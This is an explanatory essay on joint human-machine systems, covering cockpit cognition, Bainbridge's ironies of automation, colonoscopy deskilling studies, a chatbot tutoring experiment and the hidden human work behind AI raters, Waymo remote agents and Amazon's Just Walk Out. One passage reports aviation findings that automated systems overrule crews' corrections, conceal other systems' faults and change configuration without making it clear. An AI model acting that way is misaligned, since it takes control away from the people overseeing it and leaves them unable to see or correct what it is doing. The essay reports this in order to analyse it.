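In this tradition, the boundary of a system that includes both people and machines depends on the task. Some boundary is needed because pilots depend on air traffic controllers, who depend on radar engineers, who depend on the electricity supply. *Work with technology*, a chapter in a book that Hollnagel edited with Jean-Michel Hoc and Pietro Carlo Cacciabue, says that the human part of a joint system is whatever team the system needs to function, and that the machine part can be a whole aircraft, a train or a computer network.

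In the landing-speed example, if the question is how the crew matches the flaps to the speed, the system includes the two pilots, the speed card, the fuel panel, the dials and the flap handle. Controllers may tell the crew how fast to fly, but for this question their instructions are an outside input. If the question is how six aircraft approaching one runway stay apart, the system includes the controllers and all six crews, and the speed card is a detail. The wind affects both tasks, but nobody controls it, so it is part of the surroundings in both.

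This rule lets an analyst choose a boundary that hides the problem, and a narrow boundary often does. *Behind Human Error* describes a device that controlled the flow of heart and blood-pressure drugs during cardiac surgery. The user entered a rate in drops per minute, and the device counted the drops and adjusted the flow. In a series of incidents, it delivered drugs when the physicians thought it was off or halted, sometimes at a high rate and with little or no indication. The physicians saw the patient's condition change but did not suspect the device. In every case they treated the change in other ways, and the patient was not harmed.

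The device more or less met the usual guidelines for making information legible and accessible, but investigators found its worst faults only by watching it in use. Up to six devices might be set up for one operation, and they produced the most alarms as the patient came off the heart-lung machine, when the physicians were busiest. An evaluator who tried one device in quiet conditions would probably have found it only a little awkward.

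*Behind Human Error* concludes that investigators should analyse the device and the person as one system and should not attribute the cause to either. The case supports the first claim well, but the second goes too far. A hospital that has had such an incident must decide whether to withdraw the device, retrain the staff or both, and it cannot make that decision just from a finding that "the distributed system failed". The book partly concedes this when it says that redesigning the system will eventually depend on changing particular features of artefacts. Studying the person and device together is a way to identify those features, and a regulator or a court can still hold a manufacturer responsible for them.

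### When the person only fetches the data

Woods wrote *Cognitive Technologies* during a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists to problems such as diagnosing an infection. He describes a typical one, in which the user starts a session, enters the data the program requests, and accepts or rejects the solution it offers. Its designers judge it by how often the solution is right. Woods says that in practice they have used the person as an interface between the machine and the world, to gather data and filter out bad answers.

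Woods expected trouble from both jobs. The user is responsible for the outcome but can only accept or reject the machine's solution, so she may start rejecting everything, or accepting everything because the consequences for her of wrongly overruling the machine would be too serious. In 1985, researchers also knew very little about how well people can tell another decision-maker's good solutions from its bad ones. Woods's standard for success was that the pair should do better than either the person or the machine could alone, a result now usually called synergy. He thought a pair organised this way was unlikely to do better than the machine alone and might do worse.

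Woods also cites mathematical models that treat an automatic alarm and its operator as two decision-makers in series. In these models, the joint result depends heavily on where the designer sets the alarm's threshold and on how busy the operator is. For example, suppose that 10 of every 1,000 readings from a pump indicate a real fault. A sensitive setting catches 9 of the 10 faults but also goes off on 10 per cent of the 990 harmless readings, which makes 108 alarms in total. A cautious setting of the same detector catches only 6 faults but goes off on 1 per cent of the harmless readings, which makes about 16 alarms.

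| | Sensitive setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults that set off the alarm | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False alarms | 99 | about 10 |
| Faults found by an operator with time for 36 checks | 3 on average | 6 |

The operator can check only a third of the alarms from the sensitive setting, and if she picks them at random she will find 3 of the 9 faults. With the cautious setting she can check every alarm and will find 6. An engineer who wanted the alarm to miss as few faults as possible would choose the sensitive setting, and would halve the number of faults the operator finds. With three operators, the sensitive setting would be better, because they could check all 108 alarms and find all 9 faults.

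Woods also draws on studies of people advising other people. In unsatisfactory sessions at a university computing service, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought about them and announced a solution, which often solved the wrong problem. In the better sessions, the adviser and user shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods wanted machines to advise in this second way, by warning of side effects or criticising the user's plan.

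Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, observed technicians diagnosing faults in electromechanical equipment with an expert system designed to use them as data gatherers. The work kept departing from the planned procedure. Instructions left out things the technicians needed to know, people made slips they had to undo, and some situations were beyond what the program could handle. Technicians who formed their own idea of the fault and steered the program when it went off course did better than those who passively followed it.

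This is good evidence that the "data gatherer" was doing much more than gathering data. It is weaker evidence that being active caused the better results, because technicians who understood the equipment well were probably also more willing to question the program. If being active did cause them, designers could encourage it with a better interface, but if the cause was knowledge, employers have to train people first.

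*Behind Human Error* cites the study as an example of a more general pattern in which designers build new technology around textbook cases. Engineers call a system "brittle" if it works well in the situations its designers foresaw and badly outside them. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) describe keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical safeguard. All the technicians in the study were in the loop, but the safeguard was weak for those who did as the program told them, because they were poorly placed to step in when it failed.

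### Whether the instruments are part of the mind

Saying that a cockpit remembers sounds like a claim about minds, and philosophers have disagreed about such claims. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some tools are parts of their users' minds. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to write down what he learns. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto wants to go too, and looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They argue that if we would call a process cognitive when it happens inside the head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens outside.

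"The Extended Mind" does not count every tool as part of the mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he reads without a second thought. A speed card meets these standards poorly. The pilots use it for one landing, and the procedure has them check its speeds repeatedly because nobody should take those speeds on trust. Even a supporter of the extended mind might hesitate to count the card as part of the pilots' minds.

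In "The Bounds of Cognition" (2001) and later work, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the argument altogether, arguing that being coupled to a process does not make a thing part of it. The kidneys could not filter blood if the heart did not pump it through them, but the heart does no filtering. Likewise, Otto's notebook can be indispensable to his thinking without doing any of it. They add that mental states have meaning in their own right, whereas marks on paper have meaning only because people have agreed on how to read them. Philosophers dispute this last claim because they do not agree on how anything in a brain comes to mean something.

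If Adams and Aizawa are right, the pilots remember and the cockpit does not, so the title of Hutchins's paper, "How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds," is inaccurate. But a pilot who opens the booklet at the wrong card still puts the same wrong speeds on both dials, and the crew still catches the error by comparing the weights. We can replace "the cockpit remembers the speeds" with "the crew and the instruments keep the speeds available" throughout the paper without losing an observation. Epidemiologists similarly study how an infection moves through a household without claiming that the household itself has a fever.

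Adams and Aizawa distinguish a cognitive system from a cognitive process. They allow that a system might count as cognitive even if only some of its parts think, much as an air-conditioning system has parts that do not cool the air. A human-factors researcher needs only this to study a pilot and a dial together. Whether a tool is part of its user's mind matters more for other purposes. For instance, if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, someone who steals it has injured him as well as robbed him.

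They also argue that notebooks, dials and computers work in such different ways that there may be no single science of brains combined with tools, and this argument does trouble researchers. Joint-systems research has produced some "laws", but the one Bade quotes from Woods is only that it isn't cooperation if one party does everything. That is a sensible reminder to designers, but it predicts very little. The detailed findings about cockpits and infusion devices are much stronger than the generalisations built on them.

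### Teams and many tools

Woods's diagram of the imaginary expert system shows one human and one machine, and much of the later research follows that pattern. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) objects that standard models of how people work with automation are "dyadic", meaning they assume one person and one machine with a narrowly defined task. People fighting a wildfire work in several teams in different places, with many tools and often with poor maps and out-of-date information. In field studies of emergency services, hospitals and military operations, people also step in and out of one another's roles as the situation changes, so a fixed list of who does what would soon be wrong.

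The paper recommends joint cognitive systems, together with distributed cognition, as part of the solution and does not direct this criticism at them. Hollnagel and Woods can fairly say that they never limited the idea to pairs of one person and one machine. The publisher describes their *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005) as offering a framework for anything from a single person with a machine to a whole organisation, and *Behind Human Error* had already criticised the picture of a lone user absorbed in a screen in 1994.

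Even with a definition that covers teams, however, researchers still need a way to study them. Hutchins took many pages to describe two pilots and a few instruments doing a task that crews complete in nearly the same way on every flight. Six people with four tools form 45 possible pairs, not counting larger groups. Testing 200 people with the same chatbot is also far cheaper than assembling 200 emergency control rooms, which probably explains better than any theory why researchers so often study one person with one machine.

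*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* proposes that people and machines should increasingly share tasks, or pass them back and forth as circumstances change, and that designers should stop reducing people to monitors who step in when something breaks. The proposal rests partly on the expectation that people and machines will always each be able to notice or do some things the other cannot, so most tasks will go best when they work together. That may be true of responding to a wildfire, but for most tasks it is a forecast, and it may not hold indefinitely. Comparing the pair with the machine alone, task by task, would show whether adding a person improves the result.

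A more recent criticism, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), applies the idea of Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation to human factors itself. It argues that few of the field's common solutions would succeed without variability in how people work. If so, an analyst who describes a joint system from its manual will leave out part of what makes it work. Hutchins took his procedures from a manual, but the pilots also used the width of the salmon bug as a ruler, which was not in any manual.

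Such adjustments do not always succeed. *Behind Human Error* also describes physicians who were given a computerised monitoring system with confusing menus and windows. They kept the display in one fixed layout, made their adjustments in quiet periods, and stuck to a few routines to avoid getting lost. This helped, but it meant giving up most of the computer's flexibility. The physicians with the drug-infusion devices knew that setting them up was error-prone and also took precautions, but these were largely ineffective.

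## How automating one part of a task changes the person's part

The physicians who kept their monitoring display in one fixed layout were doing work that nobody had planned for them. Automating one part of a job can change the rest, because the person may also have used that part to practise, keep track of the situation or notice that something was wrong. Designers often overlook the unplanned work because they think of automation as substitution, in which a machine takes over one part of a job and the person does the rest as before.

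### Dividing the work by a list

The best-known version of the substitution idea comes from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. The report listed what people and machines each did better, as a guide to dividing work between them. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating, and doing many things at once. Engineers call this Fitts's list, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

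Some of the entries are out of date, since computers now store far more than any person can remember. Engineers have repeatedly updated the list, but David Woods and his colleagues object to the method itself, because even a current list treats a job as a set of independent parts. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker write that one component can stand in for another only if the parts do not interact and do not wear much. An autopilot cannot replace a pilot's hands the way a new light bulb replaces an old one, because flying by hand is also how the pilot feels what the aircraft is doing and stays able to fly it.

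In "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?" (2002), Dekker and Woods argued that giving a machine the work it is good at creates new human strengths and weaknesses, which designers often fail to foresee, rather than simply removing a human weakness. Fitts's list may still help with a first guess about what to automate, but designers can't use it to predict what the person's remaining job will be like.

### The job that is left over

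*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the job that automation leaves to the person. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, where operators keep temperatures, pressures and flows within limits. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what one might expect.

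Her argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. These are usually to monitor the automatic system and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Laboratory studies have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Some managers make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel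 in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one.

The operator also has to judge a machine that the plant installed because it makes these decisions better than she does. She cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". That description fits a controller that adjusts faster than anyone can follow, but some work, such as a sudoku, is much easier for most people to check than to do.

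Taking over is hard for three reasons:

- **Skill with the controls.** An experienced operator moves the process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Timing fades without practice, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from her own handling.
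- **Knowledge of the plant.** People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. The first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that the plants were relying on skills that later operators could not be expected to have.
- **Knowledge of the current state.** Operators of manual plants would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who responds to an alarm has no such time.

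Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but they are likely to have less skill and a heavier workload. The job is also dull, yet it carries responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

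"Ironies of Automation", by Lisanne Bainbridge, opens with a 1975 remark by Bibby and colleagues that "automated systems still are man-machine systems". Bainbridge goes further, concluding that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. She expected that people would always have a substantial part, because some operations are not worth the cost of automating and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no people in them.

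The word "may" matters in that conclusion. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown for plants that can shut down cheaply and safely, since they do not need an operator to rescue them. Her argument applies best to systems that must keep running through a failure, such as an aircraft in flight.

### Automation that hides a fault or resists the crew

Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. An autopilot, for example, can hold an aircraft level while ice builds up on a wing. The pilots may notice nothing until the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects, leaving them with an aircraft that is already hard to fly.

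Rayo and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 when they re-analysed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. For each event they traced how the crew's actions, the automation's behaviour and the actual situation came apart, and how the crew dealt with the mismatch. Woods (2025), in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, a set of slides, lists their findings. Automated systems can:

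- counteract or overrule a crew's attempts to fix a worsening situation;
- conceal the misbehaviour of other automated systems, or compensate for it until the aircraft is in an unusual state that is harder to recover from;
- pass a fault to systems that would otherwise have been unaffected, so that a backup fails together with the thing it backs up;
- change their configuration without making this clear, so that the crew does not know who or what is in control of a function;
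- hand control back late and abruptly, sometimes in a busy phase of flight when there is little time for diagnosis.

Safety features can make a problem worse, since a warning that fails to sound delays diagnosis and a false one can prompt the wrong action. In these events, the crews played a central part in resolving the problem by reconfiguring the automation. Fitts's list doesn't include this work, which exists only because crews have several automated systems to manage.

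Conflict between crew and automation can be fatal, as it was in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. After a sensor failed, software that the pilots had not been told about repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to *The ironies of human factors*, the software was meant to reduce differences from earlier 737s, and the manufacturer insisted that pilots moving from those models needed no training.

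Rayo and colleagues chose 18 events in which something had gone wrong, so their study can show that these mechanisms exist, but not how common they are or how often automation prevents accidents. In *Aircraft automation and human performance*, a dissertation that draws on 496 reports from NASA's aviation incident database, Hörhager (2025) notes that pilots mostly rate automation positively and that accident rates are falling, but that automation can add to pilots' mental workload in critical situations. Automation probably accounts for some of the decline in accidents, but engines, weather forecasting and training have improved too.

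Pilots who get less practice can also lose confidence. *Cockpit Automation*, from the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, describes pilots who are fully confident of controlling the flight path only when every automated function is available. They are reluctant to switch any of these functions off, even when the situation calls for it, so they get even less practice.

### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

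The most discussed recent evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. Detection software marks suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

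Four Polish centres installed such software in late 2021. After that, whether it was switched on depended on the date of the appointment. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before and the three months after it was installed. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

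A drop this large is unlikely to be chance, but the design cannot show that the software caused it. The date determined which patients were examined with the software, but doctors were not assigned to work with or without it, and there were no comparison centres without it, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Poland suspended its screening colonoscopies on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, rather than just change their habits.

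One of the study's secondary results gives these doubts some weight. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations they did *with* the software, also below the original 28.4 per cent, though the difference was not statistically significant. If the doctors had only become worse at working unaided, the software should have made up for some, perhaps all, of the decline. A fall in both groups would also fit a change in patients or workload, or doctors looking less carefully in general.

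Budzyń and colleagues use the same numbers to suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because the doctors in the unaided group had also been using it and had become worse without it. In the later period the software appears to add 2.9 points, but doctors using it did 3.1 points worse than in the earlier period.

A much larger American study tests that suggestion. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers hospitals for military veterans, some of which were randomly selected to receive detection software. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the 42 sites with the software and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at 97 sites without it. Because the comparison sites never had the software, a loss of skill from using it cannot explain the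 difference. The study had no record of which examinations used the software, so it does not show whether doctors at the sites that received it got worse at working unaided.

Researchers have to take the software away to find out whether a loss persists. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues did this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), with 13 doctors in Norway and 5,013 colonoscopies. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that does not require a laboratory result.

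| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using the software was statistically significant. For the experienced group, the confidence interval for the change from the first phase to the last extends to a fall of roughly five points, so the trial makes a large lasting loss unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. The less experienced doctors might have improved over two years anyway, which could hide some loss.

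Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, appearing while doctors switch between aided and unaided work and fading once the software is gone. But in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese hospital with the software in half its examination rooms. This counts against a simple version of that explanation, although doctors could also have improved for other reasons in that time.

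*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, points out that in the Japanese data, doctors working without the software found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter's explanation is that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. That would be a clear case of automation changing the person's part, since the doctor is still supposed to examine the whole bowel. But the hospital did not assign patients at random, and such a large difference in cancers could mean that sicker patients were examined without the software.

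*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

### Practising with a chatbot

The causal evidence is firmer for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. After a mathematics lesson, the students worked through practice problems with their notes and textbook. One group also had an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, a second had a tutoring version, and a third had no AI. All the students then took an exam without any help.

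During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutoring version scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely removed this harm, but its users' lead in practice did not carry over to the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice marks would have concluded that students were learning a great deal from both chatbots.

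The tools were assigned at random, so the lower exam marks cannot be due to weaker students choosing the chatbot. Bastani and colleagues attribute the marks to students using the chatbot as a "crutch". Like Guest's child with a calculator, these students missed the practice they needed to learn a skill, rather than losing one they already had. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how a chatbot would affect a trained mathematician.

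The study also does not show which feature of the tutoring version helped. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, that version included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The study used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. A more accurate chatbot would probably raise the practice marks further, but it would give students even less reason to work out the answers themselves.

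### When losing a skill is acceptable

Some loss of skill is acceptable if the result is better. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the process "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study. A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths may spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues distinguish this slow change from the immediate mistake of accepting a wrong suggestion, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is absent or misleading. The Polish study did not measure where the doctors' attention went, so reallocation is as unproven there as deskilling.

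Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how often people have to work without the machine. Suppose that detection software raises the share of patients in whom doctors find adenomas by four percentage points when it is on, but that the habit of using it lowers that share by six points when it is off. A clinic that uses the software in more than 60 per cent of examinations will then find adenomas in more patients than it did before, while an otherwise identical clinic that uses it on alternate days will find them in fewer.

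Whether a manual skill is worth keeping up also depends on whether it would help in an emergency. Bainbridge points out that some failures, such as certain faults in a pressurised-water reactor, develop within seconds and without warning. No operator could respond in time, however well practised, so keeping up manual skill for such a fault would be wasted effort. The plant needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Manual skill can be more useful in an aircraft, where the crew may have several minutes to work out what is wrong.

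Jason Dominitz, who led the American study, compares detection software to blind-spot indicators in cars. In an interview with GI & Hepatology News, he asked whether drivers come to depend on the indicators so much that they have more accidents without them, but also what it means if the indicators prevent accidents. The veterans' health service has since bought the software for all its facilities. In a survey of 124 of the doctors, about a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

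Where a skill is worth keeping, Bainbridge mainly recommended practice. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that is impractical, train on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general problem-solving strategies rather than set responses. Designers can help by making automatic systems fail obviously and by having computers reach decisions in a way the operator can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. She found it ironic that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

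Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the software switched off and keep separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. The separate records would be easy to keep and would show whether a problem exists. Switching the software off for real patients is harder to justify. If the American figures apply, doctors would find an adenoma in about four fewer of every hundred patients they examined without it, which is a good reason to do most of the practice on recorded or simulated examinations.

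## The hidden workers inside systems that look automatic

The doctors in the colonoscopy studies worked in full view, so people were unlikely to credit their work to the software. Other systems rely on people whom the customer never sees. Observers who count only the machine as the system will mistake those people's work for the machine's ability, instead of crediting the result to the whole service, including its staff.

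### The chess player and the human computers

The chess-playing Mechanical Turk toured from the late eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth. It was a puppet above a cabinet, and as Guest recounts, a person hidden in the cabinet controlled it. Its opponents saw the puppet move the pieces and thought that clockwork was beating them. The Turk could not have played without the hidden person, so a complete record of its games would measure only how well the people inside played chess.

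The wartime codebreaking machines are a harder case because they did real work. Colossus, an electronic machine that British codebreakers used against German teleprinter ciphers, could count patterns in a message far faster than a person. Members of the Women's Royal Naval Service operated it. The historian Mar Hicks, whom Guest quotes, describes their two weeks of training in binary arithmetic, the teleprinter alphabet, reading punched tape by eye, and the structure of the machines. Hicks says the codebreaking depended on the women's skill and knowledge of theory, though many people assumed the work was unskilled drudgery because women did it.

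Before NASA used electronic computers, "computer" was a job title there for people who did calculations. Katherine Johnson, who did this work, could calculate backwards from where a space capsule had to land to the moment of launch. When NASA began to use electronic computers, her colleagues asked her to check a trajectory that one of the machines had calculated, and she confirmed it was correct. Guest argues that the rise of electronic computers made it easier to write women like Johnson and the Colossus operators out of history.

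A person hidden inside the Turk played its chess, but NASA's computer did calculate the trajectory, and Johnson's own check confirmed the result. People wrote the computer's program and established that its answer could be trusted. An accurate history has to credit them for that work while acknowledging that the computer did the calculation.

### Work before use

Hidden workers can contribute before anyone uses a system, during use or afterwards. One way to tell which is to imagine that they all go on strike this morning. If they only prepared training data, the finished model will give the same answers as yesterday. If they help during use, some customers will get worse service today, or none. If they correct mistakes afterwards, today's service will look normal, but uncorrected mistakes will accumulate. The "labour obfuscation" row in Guest's table does not record this timing.

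Language models have required a lot of human work before use. In one common method, a person compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. People also write example answers for the language model to imitate.

Fortune (2025) reported a union's complaint about GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. The union said that GlobalLogic managed around 1,800 people rating, labelling and training for Google's AI products, and alleged that it had banned discussion of wages in its online forums and fired a worker for starting conversations about pay. According to the Guardian's interviews with workers, quoted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, a group of "super raters" grew from 25 people in 2023 to almost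 2,000. General raters started at $16 an hour and super raters at $21, more than data labellers earn in Africa and South America. More than 200 of the contractors lost their jobs in 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that many of them believed it was because they had complained about pay, while Google said that GlobalLogic was responsible for its employees' working conditions.

Raters elsewhere do similar work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* is based on interviews with more than 50 data workers, nearly all of whom helped train language models by writing prompts or evaluating outputs. In January 2026, Dublin workers at Covalen, which provides AI training and other services to Meta, went on strike for union recognition and better wages, according to SOMO.

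Developers now also use models to write training examples and grade answers, which should reduce the need for raters, but the published figures do not show by how much. The number of super raters at GlobalLogic multiplied after 2023, when developers were already using model-generated data, and the later job cuts could reflect automation, a dispute over pay or an ordinary reduction in orders. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Google was developing a model to rate answers and that some workers feared they were training their own replacements, but it was unclear whether the model was ready to take over. The hours of human work that went into each successive model would be a better measure than headcount of how far model-generated data has replaced people.

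Even when AI generates an example, a person may still have to label it. Amazon (2024) said that staff working on Just Walk Out, its system for shops without checkouts, annotated AI-generated shopping data as well as real data. That was a vision system in 2024, so it is little evidence about today's language models, which can grade much text themselves. Where a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic and much computer code, developers may need no raters, although people may still write some of the problems.

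### Work during use

Driverless taxis have remote staff on duty during rides. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. The agents answer questions that the driving software sends when it encounters something ambiguous, rather than watching the cars continuously. An agent might identify an object or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the software can use or reject the advice.

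Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes per ride, including time spent waiting for questions. So they cannot be driving the cars the way the person in the cabinet played the Turk's chess. But we cannot tell from this average how many rides would have gone wrong or stopped without an agent.

Seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles refused to disclose how often their remote agents step in, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a critical report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The companies' letters to the senator do describe what the agents can do, and the limits differ. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that the company's specialists can only advise its driverless trucks, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling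 off the freeway. Tesla's operators can, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo's letter, published in the same file as Interiano's, says that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, and that requests per mile have fallen over time.

About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines. The company's chief safety officer disclosed under questioning at a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of them were there, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

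A remote agent can also make the result worse. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

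All seven companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. In Austin the software followed it, perhaps because the advice was of a different kind. Software can check a suggested path against what the car's sensors detect, but here it relied on the agent for something it could not determine confidently itself.

### Work after use

Other workers respond after something has gone wrong. In a separate case, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB says that a remote agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. Waymo's US-based team for such events also talks to passengers, arranges towing and collects data for regulators.

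Engineers also correct the system, but more slowly. In December 2025, Waymo announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles, while a federal regulator was examining reports of its cars passing school buses. The Austin incident still happened a month later. Passengers whose rides go well don't see any of this work, and counts of completed rides don't include it.

### A dispute about when people worked

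Companies and reporters can agree that people did a lot of hidden work but disagree about when they did it. In Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, cameras and shelf sensors track what customers take, so they can leave without paying at a till and get a receipt later. In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing the system from its US grocery stores, and many news reports then described it as a trick that depended on people in India watching shoppers.

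Those reports drew on an earlier article in The Information. According to the summary in *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, more than 1,000 remote workers labelled video to train the system and reviewed cases in which it failed. Retail Insight Network quotes the reporter as saying that in mid-May 2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, compared with an internal target of 20 to 50.

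Amazon said it was untrue that the system relied on people watching remotely. It said its staff label data to improve the software and do not watch live video to produce receipts. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave a fuller account to Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. He said that 700 in 1,000 "sounds high", but agreed that staff had labelled a significant share of early transactions in the large shops. He said they did this to train the software, not while it was producing receipts. He added that people do check a small portion of transactions before the customer gets a receipt, mostly ones where the software's confidence is low, but he would not give a figure.

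Kumar's account is less absolute than Amazon's denial sounds, but the two are compatible, since checking a recording before sending a receipt is not watching live video. How much the software could do in 2022 depends heavily on whether the reviews came before or after the receipts. If all 700 reviews came before and each covered a different sale, the software produced only 300 of the 1,000 receipts without help. If nearly all of them came after, as Kumar suggests, it produced nearly all the receipts without help, and the reviewers were training its successor. It is unclear from the published accounts which is closer to the truth, and a customer with a correct receipt would not have noticed the difference.

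### Whose ability a test measures

If people help run a service while it is in use, a test of the service measures the people and the technology together. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), from the IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, reported that the cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Remote agents were part of the service that produced that result. A passenger deciding whether to take a Waymo can use the figure without adjusting for the agents, because they will be on duty for her ride too.

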